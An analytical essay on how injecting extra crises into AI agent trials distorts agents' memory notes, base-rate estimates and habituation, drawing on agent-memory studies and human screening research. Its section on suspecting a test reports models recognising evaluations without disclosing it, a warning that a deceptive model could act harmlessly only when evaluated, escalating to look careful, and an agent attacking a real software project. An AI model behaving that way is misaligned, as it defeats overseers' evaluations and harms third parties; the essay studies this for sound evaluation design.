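Most of today's agents learn through text, which has no step size. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe the usual cycle in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. After a task, the agent stores a record of what it did and the outcome. It writes a general rule, summary or procedure from several such records. Before a later task, it searches its memory for relevant entries and adds them to its context. It then stores a record of that task too.

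There is nowhere in this cycle to apply an event weight. Fifty incidents leave fifty records, however little each is supposed to count. If the agent adopts a rule after three of them, such as alerting the security team about every unfamiliar login, it follows that rule in full, even if those incidents have low weights.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a memory system that IBM uses in its products. After each task, a language model writes one to three short lessons. The system groups similar lessons, and the model merges those that give the same advice into a single guideline. The system also counts how many lessons went into each guideline. In one configuration, before every task, the agent reads all guidelines with a count of three or more and a few others from similar tasks.

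Suppose the agent in the running example used this configuration, each crisis produced one lesson, and all the lessons merged into one guideline. In the trial, the agent would meet its third crisis after about 60 tasks on average. From then on it would read the crisis guideline before every task, including routine logins. In deployment, only 8% of agents would meet three crises in 1,000 tasks. For the others, the guideline would come up only when a task resembled the original incident.

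Surplus crises can also push out other lessons. Jayaram and colleagues warn that near-duplicate lessons, unless merged, take up the few places in each search. But summarizing lessons too heavily makes them less helpful. The researchers tested their system on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. When they asked for a small set of highly relevant rules, the model wrote 12, which raised the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 completed by 2.9 percentage points. The full set of 191 guidelines, 144 of which came from a single lesson each, raised it by 9.5 points.

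A short summary of a crisis-heavy history would probably keep the crisis rule, because it recurs, and drop one-off lessons about ordinary work. The agent would then do worse at some ordinary tasks, and changing the weight on the crisis rule would not restore the missing lessons.

Agents may also give a note more influence than its evidence deserves. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 language models and 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records. An agent could do each task with either of two tools, and a log of at least 180 earlier runs of each tool showed that one was clearly more reliable. In the main condition, a scripted run used the better tool and failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result of the last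 run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

With the lesson in memory, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note. Yet the lesson added no evidence about the tools beyond what was in the log and the last result. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time.

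The lesson had almost no effect when the last run had succeeded, so it seems to need a recent failure to take effect. Nakayashiki also tested only one lesson at a time, in tasks without crises. Still, oversampling gives an agent many more failures to write lessons about. In the running example, the agent would have about five failed crises to learn from, compared with an average of 0.1 in deployment.

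### Deleting, merging, down-ranking and labelling

Testers cannot scale a note, so they might edit the agent's memory instead. The nearest equivalent to a weight of 0.02 would be to delete 49 of the 50 incident notes. If the testers do this before the agent's next task, the deleted notes can have no influence, but after that the notes may already have affected the agent.

Suppose that after its third incident, the agent writes a rule to alert the security team about unfamiliar logins, and the testers delete the rule and the incident notes at the end of the trial. The records of many ordinary logins will still show the agent raising the alarm. It may conclude from them that this is normal practice and write the rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They point out that deleting a rule does not change the records it influenced or remove any later rules the agent derived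 from them. Testers would have to find and delete those records and later rules as well.

Direct evidence of error reproduction is still limited. Wang and colleagues tracked which rules were in the agent's context when it produced the records behind each new rule. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved that rule. In most of the six settings, rules that came from flagged rules were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because an agent may keep retrieving related rules for them and still fail.

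There is better evidence that storing rules can do harm. Wang and colleagues propose a design called anti-persistence, in which the agent keeps its records but throws away any advice that it writes from them as soon as the current task is over. They compared this with storing the advice for later, on simulated household and shopping tasks:

| Model | Tasks | Success when storing advice | Success when discarding it |
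|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Screening the stored rules gave mixed results. When another model, GPT-5.5, checked each new rule for the shopping tasks, the success rate of an agent that relied on stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to the anti-persistence design reduced its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

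Anti-persistence would stop a crisis rule from becoming permanent, but all 50 crisis records would stay in memory. The agent normally works from up to five records of similar tasks. For a login that looks suspicious but is harmless, all five could be records of security breaches, and the agent would base its advice on them.

Merging the 50 notes into one would give the agent as many crisis notes as it would typically have in deployment. But the merged note would still draw on 50 incidents, so it would probably be broader and more confidently worded than a note about one incident. It could also be wrong. One of the frequently derived guidelines in the IBM system was to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously passed.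 Jayaram and colleagues had to rewrite the guideline by hand. They conclude that the count shows how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct.

Merging can also destroy the information that testers need to correct for the surplus. When an earlier version of the IBM system merged lessons, it dropped the counts and other details about their origin without warning. Without those details, testers cannot tell how much of a guideline comes from injected crises.

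If the details survive, testers can weight the count. Each crisis would add 0.02 to a guideline's count instead of 1, so 50 crises would add up to 1 and the guideline would stay out of the set that the agent always reads, as it would for the 92% of natural agents that meet fewer than three crises. Down-ranking like this is the closest a text memory comes to a weighted update, but it only changes how often the agent sees the guideline. The agent still reads the full text whenever a search brings it up.

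Testers could label each note with the fact that the incident was one of about 50 in 1,000 tasks and that the real rate is one in 1,000, then leave the model to discount it. The label would also reveal to the agent that it is in a trial, which might change its behaviour. Nakayashiki's results suggest that such a label would help but might not be enough. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in those tasks and 18 in the others, but the two halves consisted of different tasks, so the statement may not explain the whole difference.

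Nakayashiki also tried changing the instructions for writing lessons. Reminding agents to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced how often they chose the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither change made a clear difference for Mistral Large 4, which still chose the worse tool at least 15% of the time. All the failures in the study were due to chance, so it is unclear whether agents with these instructions would still learn from a failure caused by a broken tool. In a crisis trial, the same instructions might keep an agent from learning a correct lesson from its one natural crisis.

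## What an agent infers from too many crises

An agent can form false beliefs from a crisis-heavy trial even if it remembers every task accurately and reasons well. If it treats the trial as a fair sample of its work, it will conclude that crises are common. It may also notice that real work would rarely produce so many, and conclude that someone is staging them.

### A sound calculation from a distorted sample

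Suppose the agent starts out believing that one task in 1,000 is a crisis, about as firmly as if it had already seen 1,000 tasks with one crisis among them. Statisticians represent such a belief with a beta distribution, which the agent can update by adding new crises and new ordinary tasks to the old counts. After 50 crises in the 1,000 tasks of the trial, its estimate of the crisis rate is

(1 + 50) / (1,000 + 1,000) = 2.55%

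In deployment it would have met one crisis on average in those 1,000 tasks, and its estimate would have stayed at 2/2,000, or 0.1%.

The difference matters when the agent sees ambiguous evidence. Suppose a warning sign, such as a login from an unfamiliar country, appears in 80% of crises and 4% of ordinary tasks. The sign is then 20 times as likely in a crisis as in an ordinary task, so its likelihood ratio is 20. By Bayes' rule, an agent that sees the sign multiplies the odds of a crisis by 20. The odds rise from 1:999 to 20:999 (a probability of 2%) with the natural estimate, and from 51:1,949 to 1,020:1,949 (34%) with the inflated one.

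Whether the agent should escalate then depends on how bad each error would be. If missing a crisis is nine times as bad as escalating needlessly, the agent should escalate whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds 10%. An agent with the natural estimate would see the sign and keep working, while one with the inflated estimate would escalate. Over 1,000 natural tasks, the second agent would on average raise about 40 false alarms and catch 0.8 crises, or 50 false alarms for every crisis caught.

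The inflated estimate also takes a long time to fall. After N natural tasks the agent will have met about N/1,000 more crises, so its estimate will be

(51 + N/1,000) / (2,000 + N)

This reaches 0.2%, still double the natural rate, when N is 47,000. An agent that gave recent tasks more weight than old ones would recover sooner.

How far the trial moves the estimate depends on how firmly the agent held its original belief. If that belief was worth 100,000 tasks of experience instead of 1,000, the trial would raise the estimate only to 0.15%, and the warning sign would imply a 3% chance of a crisis. If it was worth 100 tasks, the estimate would rise to 4.6% and the sign would imply 49%. A language model may not combine counts in this way, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

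### What language models do with a base rate

Language models become more inclined to find harm when their input contains more of it. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences, mostly from social media, and asked which sentences were harmful. They varied the harmful share of the text from 5% to 50% and repeated each setting 128 times.

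As the share of harmful sentences in a list rose, the share that the models flagged rose roughly in line with it. This was an improvement on judging sentences one at a time, when the models flagged far too many. For example, Llama-3-8B flagged 71% of the sentences in a collection where 38% were hate speech. In lists with a larger harmful share, the models also found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences, and their flags were more often correct. Their flags would be correct more often even if their judgement stayed the same, because a list with more harmful sentences offers fewer chances for a false alarm. However, the rise in the proportion of harmful sentences they found suggests that the models did judge differently.

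At the top of the range, when the harmful share rose from 25% to 50%, the models became worse at recognising harmless sentences, and their balanced score across both types levelled off or fell. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a long list gives a model a better idea of how many harmful sentences to expect, but not enough evidence about which ones they are. An agent with an inflated base rate would have the same problem with routine logins. However, these models read each list in one go and took no actions, so the experiment supports only an effect within a single context. Extending it to an agent that carries its expectations from task to task is an inference.

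If the agent's estimate is wrong, testers could tell it the true rate. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured how far such a statement moves a model's answers. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The prompt stated that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts, and Laubrock compared the resulting shift in the models' log-odds with the shift that Bayes' rule requires.

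Six base models, which had learned only to predict text, made between 6% and 51% of the required adjustment. After the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, five of the six overshot, adjusting by 1.3 to 3.9 times the required amount. When the sentence gave the human share first instead of the AI share, the adjustment by the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B fell by nearly half. Some of the overshoot may arise because the assistant versions generally tend towards more extreme log-odds, which Laubrock also observed in their responses to the texts themselves.

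If an agent responded in the same proportions when testers told it that the true rate was 0.1% instead of 2.55%, its reading of the warning sign would vary enormously:

| Adjustment made, as a share of the correct one | Probability of a crisis after the warning sign |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 6% | 30% |
| 51% | 9% |
| 100% | 2% |
| 130% | 0.7% |
| 390% | about 1 in 640,000 |

An agent at the bottom of the table would ignore almost any warning. But Laubrock's models had no run of earlier cases that contradicted the stated rate, while the agent would have 50 crises in its history.

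### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

The effect of seeing too many rare cases is better documented in people than in AI agents, because several professions involve looking for something rare. In breast cancer screening, about three images in 1,000 show cancer, but researchers often test radiologists on sets with a far higher proportion.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, had radiologists read the same 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, both when cancer was rare and when it was common. Over nine months, the researchers slipped the cases into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital, slowly enough that the overall share of cancers only rose to about 1%. Each case went to one radiologist, and none of the radiologists reported noticing that a case had been inserted. Nine months after this phase ended,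 six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the share of cancers was 50%.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one laboratory reader, and seven were found by all six.

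If a hospital used the laboratory session to predict its clinical performance, event weights would correct the share of cancers in the results but leave the estimated miss rate at 12%.

The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, because in the laboratory the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made the radiologists less careful, but they could not separate its effect from that of prevalence. Everyone in a working clinic would have noticed if the share of cancers had risen to 50%, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would have required thousands of healthy cases.

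Other comparisons have produced different results. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, this time in a set with extra cancers. They had done better and differed less from one another in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that radiologists in earlier comparisons had some aids only in the clinic, such as computer-aided diagnosis or additional images, which could explain why they did better there.

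Soh and colleagues had ten expert readers each reread 200 of their own past cases, about a tenth of which showed cancer. The readers had the same information as before, except when the researchers deliberately withheld a patient's earlier images. When they had those images, their decisions agreed with their original ones almost as well as two readings by the same person under identical conditions would. They seemed to find somewhat more cancers in the test, though the change was not statistically significant. Most sets included about as many cancers the reader had originally missed as found, so some improvement was likely on a second reading regardless of the share of cancers in the set.

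These studies compare whole settings, whereas laboratory experiments can change the prevalence alone. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such experimental comparisons from 29 publications. Participants searched images for targets such as letters, weapons in baggage or signs of disease, which were present in 1–30% of images in one condition and 40–60% in the other.

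The analysis separates two sources of error: sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report one. A stricter criterion means more misses and fewer false alarms. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was larger when prevalence differed more. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

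The true average shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. But there is little doubt that people who meet many targets need less evidence to report the next one, as Bayes' rule predicts.

### Why feedback decides the direction

The shift depends on people learning whether they were right, and it can disappear or even reverse without that feedback. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, describes a 2018 experiment in which people judged whether dots on a scale from blue to purple were blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants called more of the ambiguous ones blue. This widening of a category as its examples become rarer is called prevalence-induced concept change. In later experiments with the same range of colours, feedback after every answer reversed the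 effect, so that people became less willing to call a dot blue when blue dots were rare.

Counting the errors helps explain this. Suppose someone judges 80 images, of which 16 show cancer, and gets a quarter of each kind wrong. They will make 4 misses and 16 false alarms. If they get feedback, most of the errors they learn about will be false alarms, so they will require more evidence before answering "yes". If 40 of the 80 images showed cancer, there would be 10 errors of each kind and no such pressure. Without feedback, people can only see how often they answer "yes". If "yes" answers become rare, they may suspect that they are overlooking something and start to require less evidence. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every image increased the shift by about one standard deviation compared with no feedback.

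Wolfe tested whether these shifts last beyond the block of images that produced them. Using an app, 803 people, many of them medical students, judged whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, of which 20% or 50% showed melanomas, and gave feedback either after every answer or not at all. Participants could complete up to four blocks a day for six days, which gave Wolfe 2,080 usable pairs of consecutive blocks.

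When people got feedback, a block with 50% melanomas made them readier to report melanoma in the next block, whatever that block contained, and a block with 20% made them more reluctant. Blocks without feedback had no clear influence on the next one. The carry-over was small to moderate, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, but it was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it showed no sign of fading over gaps of minutes to days. Wolfe compares it to education and suggests that the prevalence people see in training could affect their judgement long afterwards, especially if they get little feedback in their real work.

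An agent that moves from a crisis-heavy trial into deployment is in much the same situation. In the trial, it usually finds out whether an event was a crisis, because the testers know and because a missed crisis has visible consequences. In deployment, it may get little feedback. For example, a security team might close a needless alert without replying.

The slow recovery in the Bayesian example depends on the agent learning which of its alarms were false. If it instead recorded every alarm as a crisis, it would add about 41 "crises" to its count over its next 1,000 natural tasks, nearly all of them ordinary tasks with the warning sign. Its estimate of the crisis rate would rise from 2.55% to 3.1%, and over time would settle at about 4%, the share of tasks that show the sign, however rare real crises were.

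Concept change could make matters worse. Crises suddenly become rare when a trial ends, and an agent without feedback might then start to treat milder irregularities as crises. This is speculative, because the effect is fragile even in people, and in Wolfe's study it was too weak to be statistically significant. The language models that Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested also showed the opposite pattern without feedback, finding a smaller proportion of the harmful sentences when these were rare.

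### Instructions against experience

People can also be told that the base rate has changed, but this may not be enough to undo what they have learned from experience. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026), 48 students played firefighters in a simulated burning building. Each mission had 25 cylinders, and the students had to remove the explosive ones, which differed from the harmless ones only in width, before rescuing a trapped person. Half trained on missions averaging two explosive cylinders and half on missions averaging six. The researchers then told them, correctly, whether the next missions would have a similar number, a lot more or far fewer.

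Students who had trained with six explosives and then searched for two removed more harmless cylinders than those who had trained with two, even though they knew there were now far fewer explosives. Among students who searched for six in the test, the earlier training made no difference.

The instruction was vague and gave no numbers, and the students completed only six test missions, without feedback after each one. Each group had just 12 people. Removing a harmless cylinder also took only a little time, so some students may have decided to play safe. Even so, the result suggests that if agents respond as people do, a correct announcement at the end of a trial would not immediately cancel the expectations an agent had built up.

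The evidence on agents is indirect. Laubrock's assistant models mostly overreacted to a stated rate, but they had no conflicting experience. Nakayashiki's agents had both a long log and a lesson from one unlucky run, and they sometimes followed the lesson over the log. An agent with 50 vivid incident notes and one sentence about the true crisis rate could plausibly follow either the notes or the stated rate.

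### The case for expecting more crises

A missed breach can do far more damage than a needless alert, so an agent that expects too many crises might be safer than one with accurate expectations. Experiments with people give this argument some support. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes earlier work in which people searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons that appeared in only 2% of bags. The researchers added short bursts of practice in which half of the bags contained a weapon and every answer received feedback. With these bursts, people missed weapons no more often when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did, though they raised more false alarms. The bursts also improved sensitivity in two later studies, one of professionals who screen for cervical cancer and one of airport baggage screeners.

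Chen and Howe tried a more continuous version. In the usual procedure, two people checked each image, a third settled disagreements, and 4% of the images contained a target. In the new one, a single person checked each image first, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets to 44%. The participants knew about the extra targets and why they were there.

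People found more targets under the new procedure. But with images designed to resemble tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against trying the procedure in a clinic.

Whether more alarms are worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm, and an agent with an accurate base rate can already take this into account. In the example above, catching one more crisis takes 50 false alarms. If a missed crisis were more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm, an agent that put the chance of a crisis at 2% should escalate anyway. An inflated estimate therefore helps only if the agent is otherwise too reluctant to escalate, perhaps because it underrates the harm a crisis does. Operators can correct that reluctance by instructing the agent to escalate at a lower probability, without giving it false beliefs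 about its work.

The benefit can also mislead testers, because the deployed agent will not have it. Suppose the agent that escalates above 10% has no clue to a crisis except the warning sign, and learns about every crisis afterwards. In the trial, its estimate would be high enough for it to start escalating after about 100 tasks. It would then catch 80% of crises, and its miss rate over the whole trial would be about 28%. In deployment, it would almost never meet enough crises to start escalating, so it would miss practically all of them. Event weights would still leave the miss rate estimated from the trial at 28%.

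### Suspecting a test

So far the agent has taken its tasks at face value. It could also ask whether real work would produce so many crises. Suppose it compares a crisis rate of 5% with the natural 0.1%. Each crisis is 50 times as likely under the higher rate (0.05/0.001), and each ordinary task is slightly less likely (0.95/0.999, or about 0.951). After 100 tasks with five crises, the evidence favours the higher rate by

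50^5 × 0.951^95 ≈ 2.6 million to one

This ratio is the reciprocal of the whole-run weight, so the runs that are hardest for testers to reweight are also the easiest for an agent to recognise as unnatural. Neither problem is serious with mild oversampling. At an injected rate of 0.002, a run of 1,000 tasks with two crises favours that rate over the natural one by only about 1.5 to one.

A high crisis rate could mean that someone is staging the crises, or that the agent is working for a company under sustained attack. The count alone cannot show which explanation is right, so the agent also has to consider how plausible each was beforehand. Suppose it initially gave a 1% probability to being in a test with a 5% crisis rate, and a 0.1% probability to being in a real workplace with the same rate. After the 100 tasks, it would put the probability of a test at 91%. Details of the crises, such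 as whether the attackers' messages all followed the same template, could raise or lower this figure.

Current models readily suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The institute also tested an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy institute IAPS, reports that this model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

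These figures cover tests in general and don't measure the effect of adding crises. The claim that a surplus of crises would make an agent more suspicious is an inference from the calculation above. A model that already suspects a test in 96% of cases would have little room to suspect one more often, although it might become more certain.

Suspicion matters because it can change behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently once deployed. An agent might also take more risks if it thinks nothing around it is real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes a test in July 2026 in which a Claude Mythos model wavered over whether it was in a simulation while attacking a real open-source software project. It eventually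 concluded that the consequences were real and continued the attack, so believing it was in a simulation cannot fully explain the attack.

When testers measure how a surplus of crises has changed an agent, the agent's suspicion that it is being tested could also explain almost any change they find. An agent might, for instance, needlessly escalate 6% of ordinary tasks when it thinks it is in a test, perhaps to look careful, and 1% when it thinks the work is real. If it suspects a test on 20% of tasks early in the trial and on 90% by the end, its rate of needless escalation will rise from 2% to 5.5%, even if its estimate of how often real crises happen never changes. Testers could easily attribute the rise to an inflated estimate and expect the higher rate to persist in deployment, where it might vanish as soon as the agent decided the work was real.

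Suspicion can also keep the agent's beliefs about real work from shifting much. Staged crises would give it little reason to revise its original estimate of 0.1%. If it is 90% sure that the testers staged them, and gives the remaining 10% weight to the face-value estimate of 2.55%, it would expect crises in about 0.35% of real tasks. During the trial, however, it would still be right to expect a crisis in one task out of 20, and it would behave accordingly.

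An agent's stated reasoning may not show whether it escalated because it feared a breach or because it thought it was being graded. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations far more often than it said so, and an agent that doesn't disclose its suspicion can give the same reason in either case, such as an unfamiliar login.

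## Habituation and sensitization to repeated crises

An agent may estimate correctly how common crises are and still react to the 50th differently from the first. It might stop treating security breaches as urgent, or start halting its work over every unfamiliar login. Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated event habituation, and a strengthening response sensitization. Most research on both comes from animals, so it can suggest what to test for in an AI agent but can't predict the results.

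### How the two responses differ

Davis and Egger's *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* describes a cat that turns its head when a bell rings. If the bell rings repeatedly, the cat stops turning. A different stimulus can still make it turn, so its ears and muscles have not worn out. The cat may also respond to the bell again after a mouse runs past. Psychologists call this return of the response dishabituation.

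In 1966 Thompson and Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation. Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2008), in *Habituation Revisited*, revised the list and added a tenth, for effects that last hours, days or weeks. Four of the characteristics help to separate habituation from sensitization:

- Frequency mostly affects speed. Animals usually habituate faster when a mild stimulus comes more often, and they also sensitize faster when an intense one does.
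- Intensity affects the direction. Weak stimuli produce habituation quickly, while very intense ones may produce none, or may strengthen the response.
- After a break, a habituated response recovers at least partly, though it often declines faster the next time. Sensitization may wear off sooner than habituation.
- Habituation mostly stays with the repeated stimulus and others like it, while sensitization spreads. EBSCO's *Habituation and sensitization* gives the example of people who become more sensitive to soft sounds after hearing a gunshot.

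If agents behaved the same way, fifty similar phishing emails would tend to weaken their response, and a few devastating breaches would tend to make them react more strongly to everything.

The amount of habituation also depends on how experimenters measure it. While the repetition continues, weak stimuli at short intervals seem to produce the most habituation. But in experiments that Davis and Egger describe, when all the animals later received the same test stimulus, those that had heard loud tones showed more habituation than those that had heard quiet ones, and long intervals left responses more reduced than short ones did. A response during training reflects the current stimulus as well as the animal's past, so only a common test can isolate the effect of the past. Testers of an AI agent would have the same problem if they compared its reaction to a mild breach early in the trial with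 its reaction to a severe one at the end.

### Changed responses, changed beliefs and fatigue

A higher estimate of the crisis rate can also make an agent escalate more often, but mainly when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the evidence of a breach is a million times as likely in a crisis as in ordinary work. An agent that expects crises in 0.1% of tasks would be 99.9% sure of a breach, and one that expects them in 2.55% would be only slightly surer. If the two agents react very differently to such evidence, their estimates of the crisis rate can't explain the difference.

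Fatigue, by contrast, should affect work that has nothing to do with crises. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses the word for a gradual deterioration that occurs as a language model generates a long text. The model pays less attention to its prompt, its internal representations drift, and its uncertainty becomes poorly calibrated. An agent in this condition might miss a breach, but it would probably also make mistakes in a spreadsheet.

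Three kinds of test task would therefore help testers to tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | Unmistakable crisis | Odd-looking but harmless login | Unrelated routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Weaker response | Weaker response, if it resembles the crises | Little change |
| Sensitization | Stronger response | More escalation | Possibly more escalation |
| Higher estimated crisis rate | Little change | More escalation | Little change |
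| Fatigue | More mistakes | More mistakes | More mistakes |

The line between habituation and belief is not always this clear. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, models habituation as a kind of belief updating. In his model, an animal estimates the intensity of whatever is causing a stimulus and responds according to the probability that this intensity exceeds a danger threshold. Repeated mild stimuli make the animal more certain that the intensity is below the threshold, so it responds less. Repeated stimuli above the threshold have the opposite effect. This belief is about how dangerous the event is, whereas the base rate is how often it happens. An agent could conclude from a trial that breaches are very common and also that they hardly matter.

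### A small two-process model

Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, explain the two directions with their dual-process theory, which proposes that habituation and sensitization develop independently and combine to produce the behaviour. According to *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*, habituation takes place in the pathway between a particular stimulus and its response, while sensitization raises the animal's general level of arousal. That would explain why sensitization spreads more widely.

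*Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* describes how, when a series of stimuli produces both sensitization and habituation, sensitization tends to dominate at the start and habituation later. A sufficiently strong stimulus can instead produce lasting sensitization, according to Prescott (1998) in *Interactions between Depression and Facilitation within Neural Networks*.

According to the theory, a burst of arousal causes dishabituation, but *The mechanism of dishabituation*, a study of skin conductance, found that the effect did not depend on the change in arousal after the unexpected stimulus. The theory's basic idea of two opposing processes is still enough to show why the number of crises matters.

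Let m be the number of crises an agent has already met, and R the percentage chance that it escalates the next one. Suppose that

R = 60 + 30(1 − e^(−m/3)) − 60(1 − e^(−m/20))

The agent starts with a 60% chance of escalating. Sensitization builds quickly and raises that chance by up to 30 percentage points, while habituation builds slowly and lowers it by up to 60. The constants are invented, but the exponential terms follow *Formalisation of information processing and intelligence in proteinoid networks* (2026), which gives a separate exponential formula for each process.

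| Crises already met | Points added by sensitization | Points removed by habituation | Chance of escalating the next crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 22 | 11 | 71% |
| 14 | 30 | 30 | 60% |
| 49 | 30 | 55 | 35% |

A trial with five crises would suggest to testers that crises make the agent more responsive, while a trial with 50 would suggest the opposite. They also couldn't estimate the effect of one crisis by dividing the effect of 50 by 50, because that would give a drop of half a percentage point, while the first crisis actually causes a rise of nearly six points.

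In the running example, the agent would escalate about 50% of crises over the whole trial, compared with 62% in deployment, where few agents face more than one or two. Event weights would leave the estimate at 50%.

The model can also produce both problems in the same agent. Suppose a tenth of the sensitization spreads to ordinary tasks, while the habituation applies only to crises. By the end of the trial, the agent's rate of needless escalation has risen by three percentage points, and its chance of escalating a real crisis has fallen from 60% to 35%.

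A quiet period could reverse the direction again. If all the sensitization but only half the habituation wears off during the break, the chance that an agent escalates its fifth crisis falls from 71% to 55%, which is lower than when it started.

### What could cause this in an AI agent

*Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) reviews habituation in animals, cultured nerve cells, single-celled organisms and electronic circuits. These systems have very little in common physically, so finding habituation in an AI agent would not reveal what causes it.

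Smart and colleagues treat only two characteristics of habituation as essential. The response must decline with repetition, and it must recover when the stimulus stops. An agent may not meet the second condition. Its notes do not fade while it is idle, so a response that weakens because of them might stay weak indefinitely. The words habituation and sensitization can still describe a change in an agent's behaviour, as long as they don't imply that the change has the same mechanism or timing as in an animal.

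Several features of current agents could produce such changes:

- Harmless outcomes may become precedents. Testers usually stage crises safely, so an agent's notes may record 30 breaches in which nothing was lost. At the next breach, it may retrieve these notes and decide that the matter can wait. If so, rewriting the recorded outcomes as harmful should restore its response.
- Safety instructions may lose influence as the agent's context fills up. Any long history could cause this, so the agent should respond just as weakly after an equal amount of text about routine work.
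- Testers may reward escalation. If they approve every alert and the agent's model trains on that approval, the agent may learn to raise alerts in ordinary work too. Deleting its notes would not reverse a change in the model's weights.
- The agent may copy its earlier responses. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so an agent that ignored the first few breaches may go on ignoring them, while one that escalated them may go on escalating. Two agents with the same crises could then move in opposite directions.

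The change may also be limited to the trial. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that animals sometimes habituate to a stimulus only in the setting where they experienced it. An agent that relies on notes from one workplace might likewise respond normally in another if it does not retrieve them there.

### Warnings that people stop heeding

The closest parallel in people is alarm fatigue, in which someone who receives many warnings stops reacting to them. It can involve the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false alarms, and the vigilance decrement, in which they become worse at monitoring something the longer they do it, even without false alarms. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for a similar effect among human reviewers in AI code review. It found a change in their behaviour, but not the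 deterioration in their written language that earlier research might have suggested.

The cry-wolf effect can be a reasonable response to an unreliable alarm. An agent that recognises staged crises has the same reason to discount them, since no real damage will follow. The danger is that it might also discount real crises.

More warnings do not necessarily lead to more checking, even before people tire of them. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that flags possible problems in chatbot answers, such as invented facts or excessive confidence. For one week, the extension recorded problems without showing them to its 45 users. The next week, it flagged about 44% of answers and displayed the warnings.

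Of the 45 users, 44 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But they challenged, corrected or fact-checked the chatbot, or asked it for sources, after only 10.8% of flagged answers in the week they could see the warnings, compared with 8.7% in the week they could not. This difference was not statistically significant across users. Users also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often while the warnings were on, perhaps because they relied on the tool to catch problems.

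Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. Their own study does not test for such a decline, because it compares whole weeks, not the first warning with the 30th.

### Memories of routine work

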